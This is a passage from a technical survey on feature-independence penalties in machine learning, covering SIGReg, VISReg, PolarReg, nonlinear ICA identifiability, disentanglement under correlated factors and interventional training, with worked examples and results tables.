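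Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions would take far more examples than a batch contains. LeJEPA's penalty, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), avoids this with the Cramér-Wold theorem, which holds that two distributions are equal if and only if their projections onto every line are equal. The target's projection onto any line is a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). SIGReg therefore projects the batch onto random lines, measures how far each set of projected values is from a standard Gaussian, and averages the results.

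The measure for each line is the Epps-Pulley statistic. For n projected values x₁, …, xₙ, it is

EP = n ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ̂(t) = (1/n) ∑ⱼ e^(itxⱼ).

Here φ̂ is the empirical characteristic function, which averages the cosine and sine of txⱼ over the batch. Random Fourier features are also built from sines and cosines. The term e^(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and w(t) reduces the influence of high frequencies.

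The earlier example of two Gaussian features shows how this works. A is a standard Gaussian, and B equals A or −A depending on a coin toss, so their plot looks like an X. VICReg's covariance term is zero here, and the projections onto the two axes are exactly Gaussian. But the projection onto the diagonal, (A + B)/√2, is zero half the time. Its variance is 1, the same as a standard Gaussian's, but its characteristic function at t = 2 is 0.51 instead of 0.14. In a batch of 256, with w(t) = e^(−t²/2), the expected statistic along the diagonal is about 14, compared with about 1.1 for Gaussian data.

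In many dimensions, few random lines come close to the diagonal that reveals the dependence, so SIGReg draws new lines at every step. Balestriero and LeCun placed X-shaped data in two of 512 dimensions and Gaussian noise in the rest. Gradient descent on SIGReg with 16 lines per step still turned the X into a round cloud.

A simpler statistic that compares only the mean and standard deviation along each line would reproduce VICReg's penalty if there were enough lines. Adding higher moments, such as skewness, makes training unstable, whereas the gradient of the Epps-Pulley statistic is bounded for any data. A finite number of moments also doesn't determine the distribution.

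LeJEPA's loss is (1 − λ) times an invariance term plus λ times SIGReg, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05. A large encoder they trained on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy with a linear classifier. LeJEPA doesn't need the slowly changing copy of the encoder that DINO uses, or the other devices that earlier methods used to prevent collapse.

### How closely SIGReg reaches its target

Das and Chaudhari showed that a batch can pass SIGReg's test even if its features are far from independent. They took batches of 256 representations with 64 features and confined each batch to a random 48-dimensional subspace, so at least 16 exact linear relations held among the features, a very strong form of dependence. After gradient descent on SIGReg within the subspace, every batch passed the test at the 5% level. When the subspace had only 32 dimensions, 90% of batches still passed.

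This is because each line gives a weak signal. If the features fill only 48 of 64 dimensions, their variance has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across random lines. But in a batch of 256, the sample variance along one line has a standard deviation of 0.09 even when the data is perfectly isotropic. Das and Chaudhari proved that larger batches widen the expected gap between collapsed and isotropic batches, but adding lines doesn't. With 1,024 examples, the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

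They optimised these batches to pass the test, so the experiment shows what SIGReg permits, not what training normally produces. To measure that, they used the participation ratio,

(∑ₖ λₖ)² / ∑ₖ λₖ²,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals the number of features if the variance is the same in every direction. In an encoder with 64 outputs trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. SIGReg does seem to push the representation towards the target over many batches, but slowly and incompletely.

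Das and Chaudhari proposed PolarReg as a replacement for SIGReg. It trains the lengths of the representations, and separately the angles between them, to follow the distributions they would have under an isotropic Gaussian. Its angular penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg accepted. With an early version of PolarReg, the participation ratio was 49 to 53 from epoch 40 onwards.

### Other target distributions

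*VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) addresses another weakness of SIGReg. When all the representations collapse towards zero, SIGReg's gradient vanishes, because a cosine is almost flat near zero. VISReg controls scale and shape separately. One term pushes the standard deviation of each output towards 1, and its gradient stays strong during collapse. A second term rescales the outputs, projects them onto random lines, sorts the values along each line and compares them with the sorted values expected from a Gaussian. A small third term keeps the mean near zero.

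VISReg also needs fewer lines. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, reducing the number of lines from 1,024 to 128 on a single processor lowered SIGReg's accuracy by 13.9 points and VISReg's by 2.4.

Radial-VCReg adds a term to VICReg's penalty that pushes the lengths of the output vectors in a batch towards the distribution they would have if the outputs were Gaussian. The length of a Gaussian vector with d independent coordinates follows the chi distribution, which for large d is concentrated near √d, or about 23 for 512 outputs. In the X example, VICReg's variance and covariance terms are already at their minimum, so they don't move the points, but the extra term spreads them into a rounder cloud. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that vectors can have the correct distribution of lengths without being Gaussian.

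The gains from Radial-VCReg were largest with narrow projectors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, a ResNet-18 improved from 64.23% to 65.99% with 512 projector outputs, but only from 67.99% to 68.25% with 2,048. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gain shrank from 1.5 points with 512 outputs to zero with 8,192. The extra term may help wide projectors less because they already remove much of the nonlinear dependence, as Mialon and colleagues found.

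*Rectified LpJEPA* replaces the Gaussian target with one whose features are independent, never negative and often exactly zero, like the outputs of rectified linear units. The projection of this target onto a line has no simple formula, so the method samples from the target and projects the samples together with the encoder's features. The resulting features had lower normalised HSIC than VICReg's, and the best versions reached 85.08% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 84.80% for LeJEPA and 84.18% for VICReg. SimCLR also had low HSIC but reached only 83.44%, so again independence didn't predict accuracy across methods.

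These methods apply the penalty to the projector's outputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the encoder's features, which are the ones people use. In the same experiments, a linear classifier was more accurate on the encoder's features than on the projector's outputs (84.80% against 79.52% for LeJEPA). This doesn't show that independence is harmful, because SimCLR has a similar gap of 5.5 points without an independence target.

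### What independence leaves open

Features can match an isotropic Gaussian perfectly and still each mix shape with background. Suppose S encodes shape, V encodes background, and the two are independent Gaussian features with equal variances. Then (S + V)/√2 and (S − V)/√2 are independent Gaussian features too, and the same is true of any other rotation. The penalty is therefore the same whether shape and background have separate features or are mixed. Mixing doesn't reduce a linear classifier's accuracy, because the classifier can undo the rotation, but it does mean that deleting one feature won't remove the background. The target of *Rectified LpJEPA* changes under most rotations, which rules out this particular ambiguity.

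More seriously for robustness, an encoder can satisfy the penalty without weakening the link between a spurious feature and the label. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, one feature could record whether there is water, and another whether the animal is in its usual setting (water for dogs, land for cats). The second is true for 90% of the photographs with water and 90% of those without, so the two features are exactly independent. But a linear classifier trained on them puts all its weight on water, so it fails when the proportions are reversed.

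An encoder could instead record the species and whether the animal is in its usual setting. These two features are just as independent, and a linear classifier that uses them is always right. Independence alone gives no reason to prefer this encoder to the other.

Reweighting avoids the problem in this example because it breaks the link between water and the label in the data, regardless of how the encoder represents the photographs. A penalty on the encoder doesn't change the data, so the photographs taken in water still show nine dogs for every cat.

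### Whether stricter independence raises accuracy

In the ImageNet-100 test described earlier, Das and Chaudhari found that adding a penalty to enforce independence between length and direction lowered accuracy from 81.00% to 79.98%. SIGReg reached 78.92% in the same setting. All three figures are averages over three runs. Enforcing the separate distributions of length and angle more strictly therefore raised accuracy above SIGReg's, but also enforcing independence between length and direction removed about half of the gain.

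Their explanation begins with the invariance term. If the copies of an image all have length ρ, the image contributes an amount proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much the directions of the copies differ. Suppose two images have D = 1 and D = 4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. Giving the shorter length to the second image makes the sum of ρ²D equal to 2² · 1 + 1² · 4 = 8, while the opposite assignment makes it 17. Training therefore gives shorter representations to images whose copies differ more in direction, which are often ambiguous. Their representations also tend to point in particular directions, between the classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

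This dependence between length and direction is useful. With PolarReg, a linear classifier correctly labeled 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images, but 91.8% of the tenth with the longest representations. Forcing length to be independent of direction would remove part of the information that length carries about whether the classifier is right.

*Weak-SIGReg* (Akbar, 2026) bears more directly on the value of removing nonlinear dependence, because it compares full Gaussian matching with a version that only pushes the covariance matrix towards the identity. The networks learned to classify CIFAR-100 images with labels, and the penalty served to stabilise training. One of the networks was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

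| Network | No penalty | Covariance only | Full Gaussian matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, default settings | 20.73% | 72.02% | 70.20% |
| Vision transformer, carefully tuned | 70.76% | 71.65% | 72.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.13% | 82.13% | 81.18% |
| Plain six-layer network | 26.77% | 42.17% | 35.99% |

Full matching was better in only one of the four rows, by about a point. Almost all the benefit came from preventing collapse in networks that otherwise trained badly, and controlling the covariance was enough to prevent it. The ResNet-18 trained well without a penalty and gained nothing from either one. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so nonlinear independence could still matter more under shift.

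### Transfer to new datasets

Wu and colleagues report that VISReg has the best average accuracy on six datasets that they call out-of-distribution. The table compares it with iBOT, the strongest competitor with the same architecture. iBOT, which has no independence penalty, extends DINO by also predicting hidden parts of each image. Both encoders learned from ImageNet without labels.

| Test data | iBOT | VISReg |
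|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8% | 75.7% |
| Textures | 74.10% | 75.69% |
| Galaxies | 71.65% | 74.01% |
| Aerial photographs | 91.73% | 90.91% |
| Chest X-rays | 24.80% | 24.88% |
| Retina scans | 63.75% | 62.25% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 91.84% | 93.40% |
| Average without ImageNet | 69.64% | 70.19% |

These results measure transfer to new tasks. For each dataset, Wu and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples, then tested it on other examples from the same source, so the classifier was never tested under distribution shift. If background and label are linked in both the training and test examples, relying on the background improves accuracy. Testing the hypothesis would require keeping the classifier fixed and changing the data, as the StableNet experiments did.

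The advantage over iBOT is also small, at 0.55 points, and VISReg leads on four of the six datasets. Wu and colleagues chose the number of projector outputs after looking at several results, including those on textures, galaxies and chest X-rays, which count towards the average. Their choice of 256 was the best of four settings for galaxies, by 1.3 points, but the worst for textures. With larger encoders, the scores were also close. VISReg trained on the larger ImageNet-22K averaged 72.94%, against 72.93% for DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on about ten times as many images.

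Das and Chaudhari tested PolarReg encoders by changing the data while keeping the task the same. They trained one encoder on daytime colour images from a robotics dataset and another on daytime depth images, which record distance. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise 18 scenes from the daytime features. At night, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 30.3% on colour images, but only from 79.3% to 71.6% on depth images, which depend much less on lighting.

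Training the encoder to match the lengths and angles of a Gaussian didn't stop the colour classifier's performance from falling. The experiment didn't include an encoder trained without this penalty, so the fall might have been even larger without it. But in this test, the choice of input mattered far more than any effect the penalty could have had.

### Data that keep changing

Reinforcement learning involves another kind of shift. An agent's training data change as its behaviour changes, and its training targets change because they depend partly on its own earlier predictions. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) argue that an isotropic Gaussian representation makes these changing targets easier to follow.

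They analyse a linear final layer that keeps learning by gradient descent. Let e be the difference between its current weights and the best weights at that moment, and let Σ = E[φφᵀ], where φ is the representation. If Σ stays fixed, the squared error in the weights changes at the rate

d‖e‖²/dt = −4 eᵀΣe − 2 eᵀΣ⁻¹ḃ,

where ḃ is the rate at which the average product of features and targets changes. The first term shrinks the error, and the second can increase it as the targets move. Suppose the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated. For an error of size 1 in the weight of a feature with variance 1, the first term is −4. If the variance is only 0.2, the first term falls to −0.8, and the factor Σ⁻¹ makes the effect of moving targets five times as large. With a fixed total variance, equal variances avoid such weak directions.

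This part of the argument needs no independence beyond zero covariance. Saheb Pasand and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape by its thin tails, which make extreme feature values rare. In a simulated regression with changing targets, features with unequal variances slowed recovery after each change. Heavy-tailed Laplace features made the error jump more often, even with equal variances and zero covariances. Heavy tails are a property of each feature alone, so this effect needn't involve dependence between features.

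Saheb Pasand and colleagues also trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and periodically reshuffled what the labels meant. Without SIGReg, the network recovered poorly after each change. Its variance became concentrated in a few directions, and more of its units stopped responding to any input. With SIGReg, the network recovered faster and kept more units active. On ten Atari games, adding SIGReg to a standard agent likewise kept the representation from collapsing and improved the final scores.

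In both experiments the network keeps learning after each change, so the results show how quickly it adapts. A classifier whose training ended before the data shifted cannot adapt in this way.

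## Do independent features match the real factors of variation?

Independent features don't necessarily match the factors of variation, which are the properties of the world that help generate the data. An encoder can output perfectly independent features that each mix two factors, such as shape and background, as rotated Gaussian features can. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) uses a common definition of disentanglement, which requires each factor to correspond to exactly one feature.

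Disentangled features could help under shift because a label often depends on only a few factors, so a classifier can use the features for those factors and ignore the rest. Roth and colleagues argue that the classifier also needs fewer examples to learn which features to ignore.

### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources s from observed mixtures x. In the linear case, x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. If at most one source is Gaussian, independence is enough to recover the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale.

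*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose the sources are independent, and so are the mixtures As. If all of them have variance 1, A must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The log density of independent variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. It follows that

A · diag(d₁, …, dₙ) · Aᵀ = diag(c₁, …, cₙ),

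where dᵢ is the second derivative of the log density of source i, and the cᵢ are whatever values result on the right. For Gaussian sources every dᵢ is −1 everywhere, so any rotation satisfies the equation. For non-Gaussian sources dᵢ varies from point to point. At a point where all the dᵢ differ, the equation holds only if A merely reorders the sources and flips their signs.

The source-separation test of Mialon and colleagues fits this theory, since their penalty separated linear mixtures but mostly failed on nonlinear ones.

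### Nonlinear mixtures

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear mixtures have infinitely many independent solutions. Their method extends a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take any two continuous variables X₁ and X₂, keep the first, and replace the second with

Z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Z is the rank of X₂, as a fraction, among examples with the same value of X₁. For any given X₁, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z has the same distribution for every X₁ and is independent of it. No information is lost, because X₁ and Z together determine X₂.

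For example, suppose images differ only in the brightness of an animal, S, and the brightness of its background, V, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let one feature be the total T = S + V and the other be the rank Z of S among images with the same total. For totals up to 1, S is spread evenly between 0 and T, so Z = S/T. T and Z are exactly independent and together determine S and V, but each mixes the two factors. An image with S = 0.2 and V = 0.6 has T = 0.8 and Z = 0.25. If only the background darkens, to V = 0.3, T falls to 0.5 and Z rises to 0.4.

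Replacing T with its rank makes both features uniform, so their distribution also matches that of the real factors. No measure of dependence can then distinguish the mixed features from the real ones.

The same method works for any number of variables if each new one is ranked among examples that have the same values for all the earlier ones. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, point out that the results are independent even if the real sources were not. The choice of starting variable is also arbitrary. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion.

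### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) state the problem as a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If z is a list of two or more independent factors with a probability density, then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though each output of f depends on every factor almost everywhere.

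A construction that Gresele and colleagues describe shows how to build such functions:

1. Replace each factor with its rank, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank with the value that has the same rank in a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting list, which doesn't change its distribution.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

For brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6, the Gaussian values are −0.84 and 0.25. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are −0.42 and −0.77, which convert back to 0.34 and 0.22. Other rotations of the Gaussian values give other functions of the two brightnesses.

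Suppose a decoder generates images from z. A second decoder can take f(z), invert f, and then apply the first decoder. Both produce exactly the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only images cannot determine whether z or f(z) generated them. If the method's features match one, they are mixtures of the other.

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have more structure, and that a network's architecture may favour solutions that match it. In that case, the network would find the right solution because of its architecture rather than because the features are independent.

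### What restores recovery

Data from more than one distribution can rule out false solutions. Suppose a second set of images was taken at night, when V is uniform between 0 and 0.5. S and V are still independent, but T and Z are not. When T is 0.4, Z can take any value between 0 and 1, but when T is 0.8, S must be at least 0.3, so Z must be at least 0.375. An encoder whose features must be independent in both sets therefore can't use T and Z.

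The general version assumes an auxiliary variable u, such as a time segment, a country or a class label, that changes the distributions of the factors. Given u, the factors must be independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* sketches a proof for the case in which the log density of factor i is

log p_u(sᵢ) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{u,i} qᵢ(sᵢ).

Only the number λ_{u,i} changes with u. Subtracting the log density of the images in one segment from that in another cancels every term without qᵢ, including the term for how the mixing stretches space. If two encoders explain the data equally well, the remaining terms give one linear equation per segment. If there are more segments than factors and the segments vary enough, the functions q for one encoder must be linear mixtures of those for the other. Linear ICA can then separate these mixtures. The method recovers only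 qᵢ(sᵢ), so it loses the sign of the factor if qᵢ is a square.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still assumes that each observation comes with such an auxiliary variable.

Time can serve a similar purpose. If the factors are independent time series, each factor's current value is independent of the current and past values of every other factor. A false solution would have to meet all these conditions at once. Recovery then requires each factor to depend strongly enough on its own past.

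Other theories restrict how the factors combine to form an observation. Gresele and colleagues require small changes in different factors to move the observation in directions at right angles. In the brightness example, S and V meet this condition because changing S affects only the animal and changing V affects only the background. Raising T brightens both, while raising Z brightens the animal and darkens the background. For totals up to 1, these two directions are at right angles only when Z is 1/2, so the condition excludes T and Z. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes that the mixing is sparse, and recovers the factors up to order and linear rescaling without an auxiliary variable.

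The missing information can also come from labels for the factors, pairs of images that differ in one factor, or interventions that set a factor directly.

### Twelve thousand encoders

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether standard methods recover the factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 encoders on seven sets of simple images with known factors that varied independently. They used six kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean and a variance for each feature, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random draw with that mean and variance. The methods add penalties that push the drawn feature values towards independence.

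The penalties generally made the random draws less correlated. But the means, which people usually use as features, generally became more correlated as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was a method that directly penalises the covariance of the means.

No method was consistently best at recovering the factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Choosing good settings without labels was also difficult. When Locatello and colleagues applied the best settings for one dataset and score to another dataset and score, the result matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

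They also tested whether disentangled features let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They divided the classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000, and found that this ratio was not reliably higher for features with higher disentanglement scores. Few of the encoders were well disentangled, so the test provides little evidence about what fully disentangled features would achieve.

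### Shape and colour

So far we have assumed that the real factors are independent, and the difficulty has been finding them among many independent solutions. If the factors are correlated in the training data, an independence penalty discourages the model from learning them.

Suppose each image shows a square or a circle, in red or blue, with each shape and each colour equally common. In the training data, 90% of squares are red and 90% of circles are blue. An image is a match if it shows a red square or a blue circle. If one feature records the shape and another records whether the image is a match, the two features are exactly independent in the training data. They also preserve all the information about shape and colour, since together they determine the colour.

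But colour is an exclusive-or of these two features. A linear classifier can be right on at most three of the four combinations, so the best one misclassifies a combination that makes up 5% of the training data. For example, it could answer "red" only for matching squares and get red circles wrong. If the share of matches falls to 10%, that combination makes up 45% of the data.

Ordinary logistic regression doesn't learn this rule. Squares and circles are mirror images of each other in these data, so the fitted model gives the match feature no weight and predicts colour from shape alone. The table shows the percentage of colours that each classifier predicts correctly.

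| Features and classifier | 90% matches (training) | 50% matches | 10% matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, linear | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape and match, best linear rule | 95 | 75 | 55 |
| Shape and match, logistic regression | 90 | 50 | 10 |

An independence penalty discourages learning shape and colour as separate features, even though they are correct both in training and after the shift, because their correlation in training is 0.8. A nonlinear classifier could compute colour from shape and a feature for whether the two match, but only 10% of its training examples would show that it needs both. Reweighting the data first to make shape and colour independent would remove the penalty's conflict with the correct features.

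### Encoders trained on correlated factors

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that this conflict is general for models that generate images from independent features. If the real factors are dependent, and a smooth invertible function connects them to the features, the model can match the image distribution exactly only if its features mix the factors.

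The shape and colour example shows why, although its factors are not continuous. A model with independent features for shape and colour would generate mismatched images half the time instead of 10% of the time. Describing the data with this model would take an extra 0.53 bits per image, which is the mutual information between shape and colour. A model with one feature for shape and another for whether the colour matches it would avoid this loss.

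Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models on simple images in which one pair of factors rose together. They scored how hard the two factors were to separate in the learned features, with higher scores meaning more mixing. The table gives the score for the correlated pair, with the median score for the other pairs in brackets.

| Images and correlated factors | No correlation | Moderate | Strong |
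|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a room: size and viewing angle | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.38 (0.09) |
| Flat shapes: orientation and position | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.13) |
| Robot arm: two joints | 0.16 (0.15) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.20 (0.16) |

The effect is large for the dataset of objects in a room and small for the other two. When size and angle were strongly correlated, one feature typically followed the direction in which both increase, and another followed the smaller deviations from it. These features are more like shape and match than like shape and colour.

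Träuble and colleagues corrected much of the mixing with a few labels. They fitted a linear regression that predicts size and angle from the two mixed features of each trained model. With 100 labelled images, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strong correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the moderate one. With 10,000, the score for the strong correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.15. Linear regression worked less well for factors without a natural order, such as colour.

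Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked even better and often produced perfectly disentangled features. The factors were still correlated across these pairs. If size changed within a pair, for instance, the new size had to be one that was likely at that viewing angle, so the change was usually small. Changing one factor at a time was still enough to separate them.

### Independence once a factor is known

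Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, show that even with labels for every factor, independent groups of features can't fully encode factors that are dependent. Let z₁ be the group of features meant to encode factor s₁, and z₂ the group for s₂. If z₁ determined s₁ and z₂ determined s₂, then independence between z₁ and z₂ would make s₁ and s₂ independent too. So if the factors are dependent, at least one group must lack some information about its own factor. In the shape and colour example, the match feature on its own contains no information about colour.

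Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which is that the groups be independent among examples with the same value of a factor:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information z₁ and z₂ carry about each other once s₁ is known. Features for shape and colour meet both conditions, because the shape feature is constant among images of the same shape and the colour feature is constant among images of the same colour. Features for shape and match don't meet both, because among red images every square is a match and no circle is, so each feature determines the other.

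They first apply the idea to a problem they can solve exactly. Two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the model must estimate each factor from noisy measurements of both. Their results correspond to noise with a tenth of each factor's variance. The table shows the percentage of the factors' variance that each of three models explains. The last column, for a reversed correlation, follows from the same equations.

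| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 (training) | 0 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Also independent features | 69.8 | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| Also conditionally independent features | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The first model estimates the first factor as 0.81 times the first measurement plus 0.14 times the second. The second term helps cancel noise while the correlation lasts but makes the estimate worse afterwards. Full independence forces the model to subtract a large part of the second measurement, which gives worse estimates at every correlation shown. With conditional independence, the model estimates each factor only from that factor's own measurement. This loses one percentage point in training, and shift causes no further loss.

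The first model benefits from combining the measurements only because they are noisy. Funke and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training did well on clear images of digits, so they covered parts of the digits to create ambiguity.

For deep networks, they enforce the condition with an adversarial network. From each batch they select the images that share a value of one factor, such as all the smiling faces. They keep the features for that factor in place and shuffle the other features among the selected images. A classifier learns to distinguish real combinations from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to produce features for which the classifier can't do this. The procedure requires factors with separate categories, and it takes more computation as the number of factors and categories grows.

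One test of the conditional penalty used photographs of faces, with training images chosen so that most men were smiling and most women were not. The model with ordinary training misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the model trained with the conditional penalty. The penalty for full independence did well when the correlation reversed but poorly on new data with the training correlation. In another test on pairs of partly covered digits, the conditional penalty was again less sensitive to changes in the correlation than either of the other objectives.

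These results support the claim that the type of independence matters, but they don't show that this method is the best use of the labels. Anyone who knows both factors for each image can also reweight the four combinations directly. Funke and colleagues compare three objectives, none of which does this. They found that the conditional penalty still had an advantage when many labels were missing, but a user must know in advance which correlations are likely to change.

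### Requiring only that all combinations be possible

Another proposal needs no labels and lets features stay correlated, requiring only that they have a factorised support. This means that every combination of their values can occur, however rarely. Independence implies a factorised support, but the reverse is not true. In the example, shape and colour are correlated, but their support factorises because red circles and blue squares also occur.

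In *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), Wang and Jordan derived this criterion from a causal definition of disentanglement and turned it into the independence-of-support score, which measures disentanglement without labels. Roth and colleagues reached the same criterion separately by looking for an assumption weaker than independence.

Roth and colleagues penalise missing combinations. For each pair of features, they combine every value of the first in a batch with every value of the second. They then find the combination that is farthest from any real example in the batch, and add up these distances over all pairs:

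∑ᵢ<ⱼ max_{z ∈ Zᵢ × Zⱼ} min_{z′ ∈ Zᵢⱼ} ‖z − z′‖.

Zᵢ × Zⱼ contains all combinations, and Zᵢⱼ contains the real pairs. If a batch contains the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the missing combination (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the nearest real pair, so the penalty is 1. Adding one example of (1, 0) would reduce the penalty to zero. The loss also includes an image reconstruction term to prevent collapse.

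The penalty depends on rare examples appearing in the batch. With 90% matches, about 93% of 64-image batches contain both a red circle and a blue square. With 99% matches, only about 7% do, and in the rest the penalty counts against the real factors.

Requiring a factorised support also can't identify the factors by itself. Every independent solution has a factorised support, so the weaker criterion admits all the false solutions that independence admits, including shape and match. Its advantage is that it also admits the real factors when they are correlated. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on the encoder and decoder architecture to find the right solution.

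They trained more than 20,000 models on the same three kinds of images as Träuble and colleagues. The table shows median disentanglement scores on uncorrelated test data, where 100 means each feature is useful for predicting only one factor. The β-VAE is a standard method that penalizes dependence between features. "Shared cause" means that one factor was correlated with all the others in training.

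| Images | Training correlation | β-VAE | Support penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a room | None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| Objects in a room | One pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Objects in a room | Shared cause | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| Flat shapes | None | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
| Flat shapes | Shared cause | 11.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Robot arm | None | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Robot arm | Shared cause | 11.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

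Adding the support penalty improved every score. But the gains are also large when the factors are uncorrelated, so tolerance of correlation can't be the whole explanation. The features also remain far from disentangled in the harder cases, scoring about 16 on flat shapes and on the robot arm. Roth and colleagues compare the methods at their best settings, which Locatello and colleagues showed are hard to find without labels.

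To test usefulness under shift, they kept the encoders fixed and trained decision trees to predict the factors from the features. The support penalty made little difference when the training and test correlations were similar, but gave relative improvements of up to 28% when the correlations differed greatly. It also helped more when labels were scarce. On uncorrelated data, the relative improvement rose from 4% with many labels to 45% with few.

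However, the trees learned from features of the test data, so this experiment shows that the encoder kept information a new classifier could use after the shift. It doesn't show that a classifier trained before the shift would stay accurate.

### Combinations absent from training

If red circles and blue squares never occur in training, neither proposal can separate shape from colour. Two copies of the shape feature meet Funke and colleagues' condition, because both are constant once the shape is known. The support penalty counts against the real factors because two of their four combinations are missing. The encoder's output for a red circle then depends on its architecture and on what it has learned from the other factors.

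Early studies of such cases disagreed. According to Roth and colleagues, 2021 work by Dittadi and colleagues pointed to some benefits of disentangled features on data outside the training distribution. Montero and colleagues removed certain combinations of factors from the training data, and their 2022 work raised doubts about whether disentanglement helps a model handle new combinations.

Träuble and colleagues found that an encoder can represent new combinations of factors without separating the factors. They trained 180 models on images of objects whose size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, and examined the one with the highest disentanglement score. Its features kept the uncorrelated factors apart but mixed size with angle. They then gave it images of large objects at small angles, a combination with practically zero probability in training. The model reconstructed these images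 correctly, and their positions in feature space extended the grid formed by the training images. In this model at least, the encoder preserved information about both factors. A classifier trained on the correlated images could still get size wrong, because almost none of those images would show how the two mixed features relate to size alone.

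## Is it better to require independence only between chosen quantities?

A penalty that makes all features independent works against the correct features when the real factors are correlated. Like Funke and colleagues, other researchers therefore require independence only between particular quantities, and only where the process that generated the data implies it. Their methods need more information than StableNet does, such as labels for the spurious feature, data from an experiment, or a view about what causes what.

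### Independence created by an intervention

A hard intervention sets a variable to a value chosen without regard to its usual causes, which makes the variable independent of them. Pneumonia, for example, can cause fluid to build up around the lungs. A network trained on chest X-rays of ordinary patients may learn to predict pneumonia from the fluid, and then fail on patients whose fluid has another cause. If a hard intervention assigned the fluid by coin toss, the fluid would be independent of pneumonia.

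*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) builds a training method called RepLIn on this idea. Suppose A causes B, and an intervention sets B at random. The network computes one group of features, F_A, to predict A and another group, F_B, to predict B. F_A and F_B should be independent in the interventional data, because A and B are, but there is no reason to make them independent in ordinary data, where A and B are dependent.

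RepLIn adds two terms to the usual prediction loss:

L = L_pred + λ_dep L_dep + λ_self L_self.

- L_dep is the normalised HSIC between F_A and F_B, computed only on interventional examples. If B has several causes, RepLIn adds up the values for all of them.
- L_self falls as each group of features becomes more dependent on its own label. It covers all examples and uses linear kernels. Without it, the features could satisfy L_dep by carrying irrelevant information.

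### How much interventional data is enough

Sreekumar and Boddeti use a linear case to explain why ordinary training fails. The network receives noisy measurements of A and B, and in ordinary data B = wA. The best linear predictor of A also uses the measurement of B, unless all the training data are interventional. The table shows the squared error in predicting A when w and all the variances are 1, as in one of their simulations.

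| Predictor of A | Ordinary data | Interventional data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 1% interventional data | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Trained with 50% interventional data | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Uses only the measurement of A | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third predictor is the robust one, but it is worse on ordinary data, so minimising the training error doesn't lead to it.

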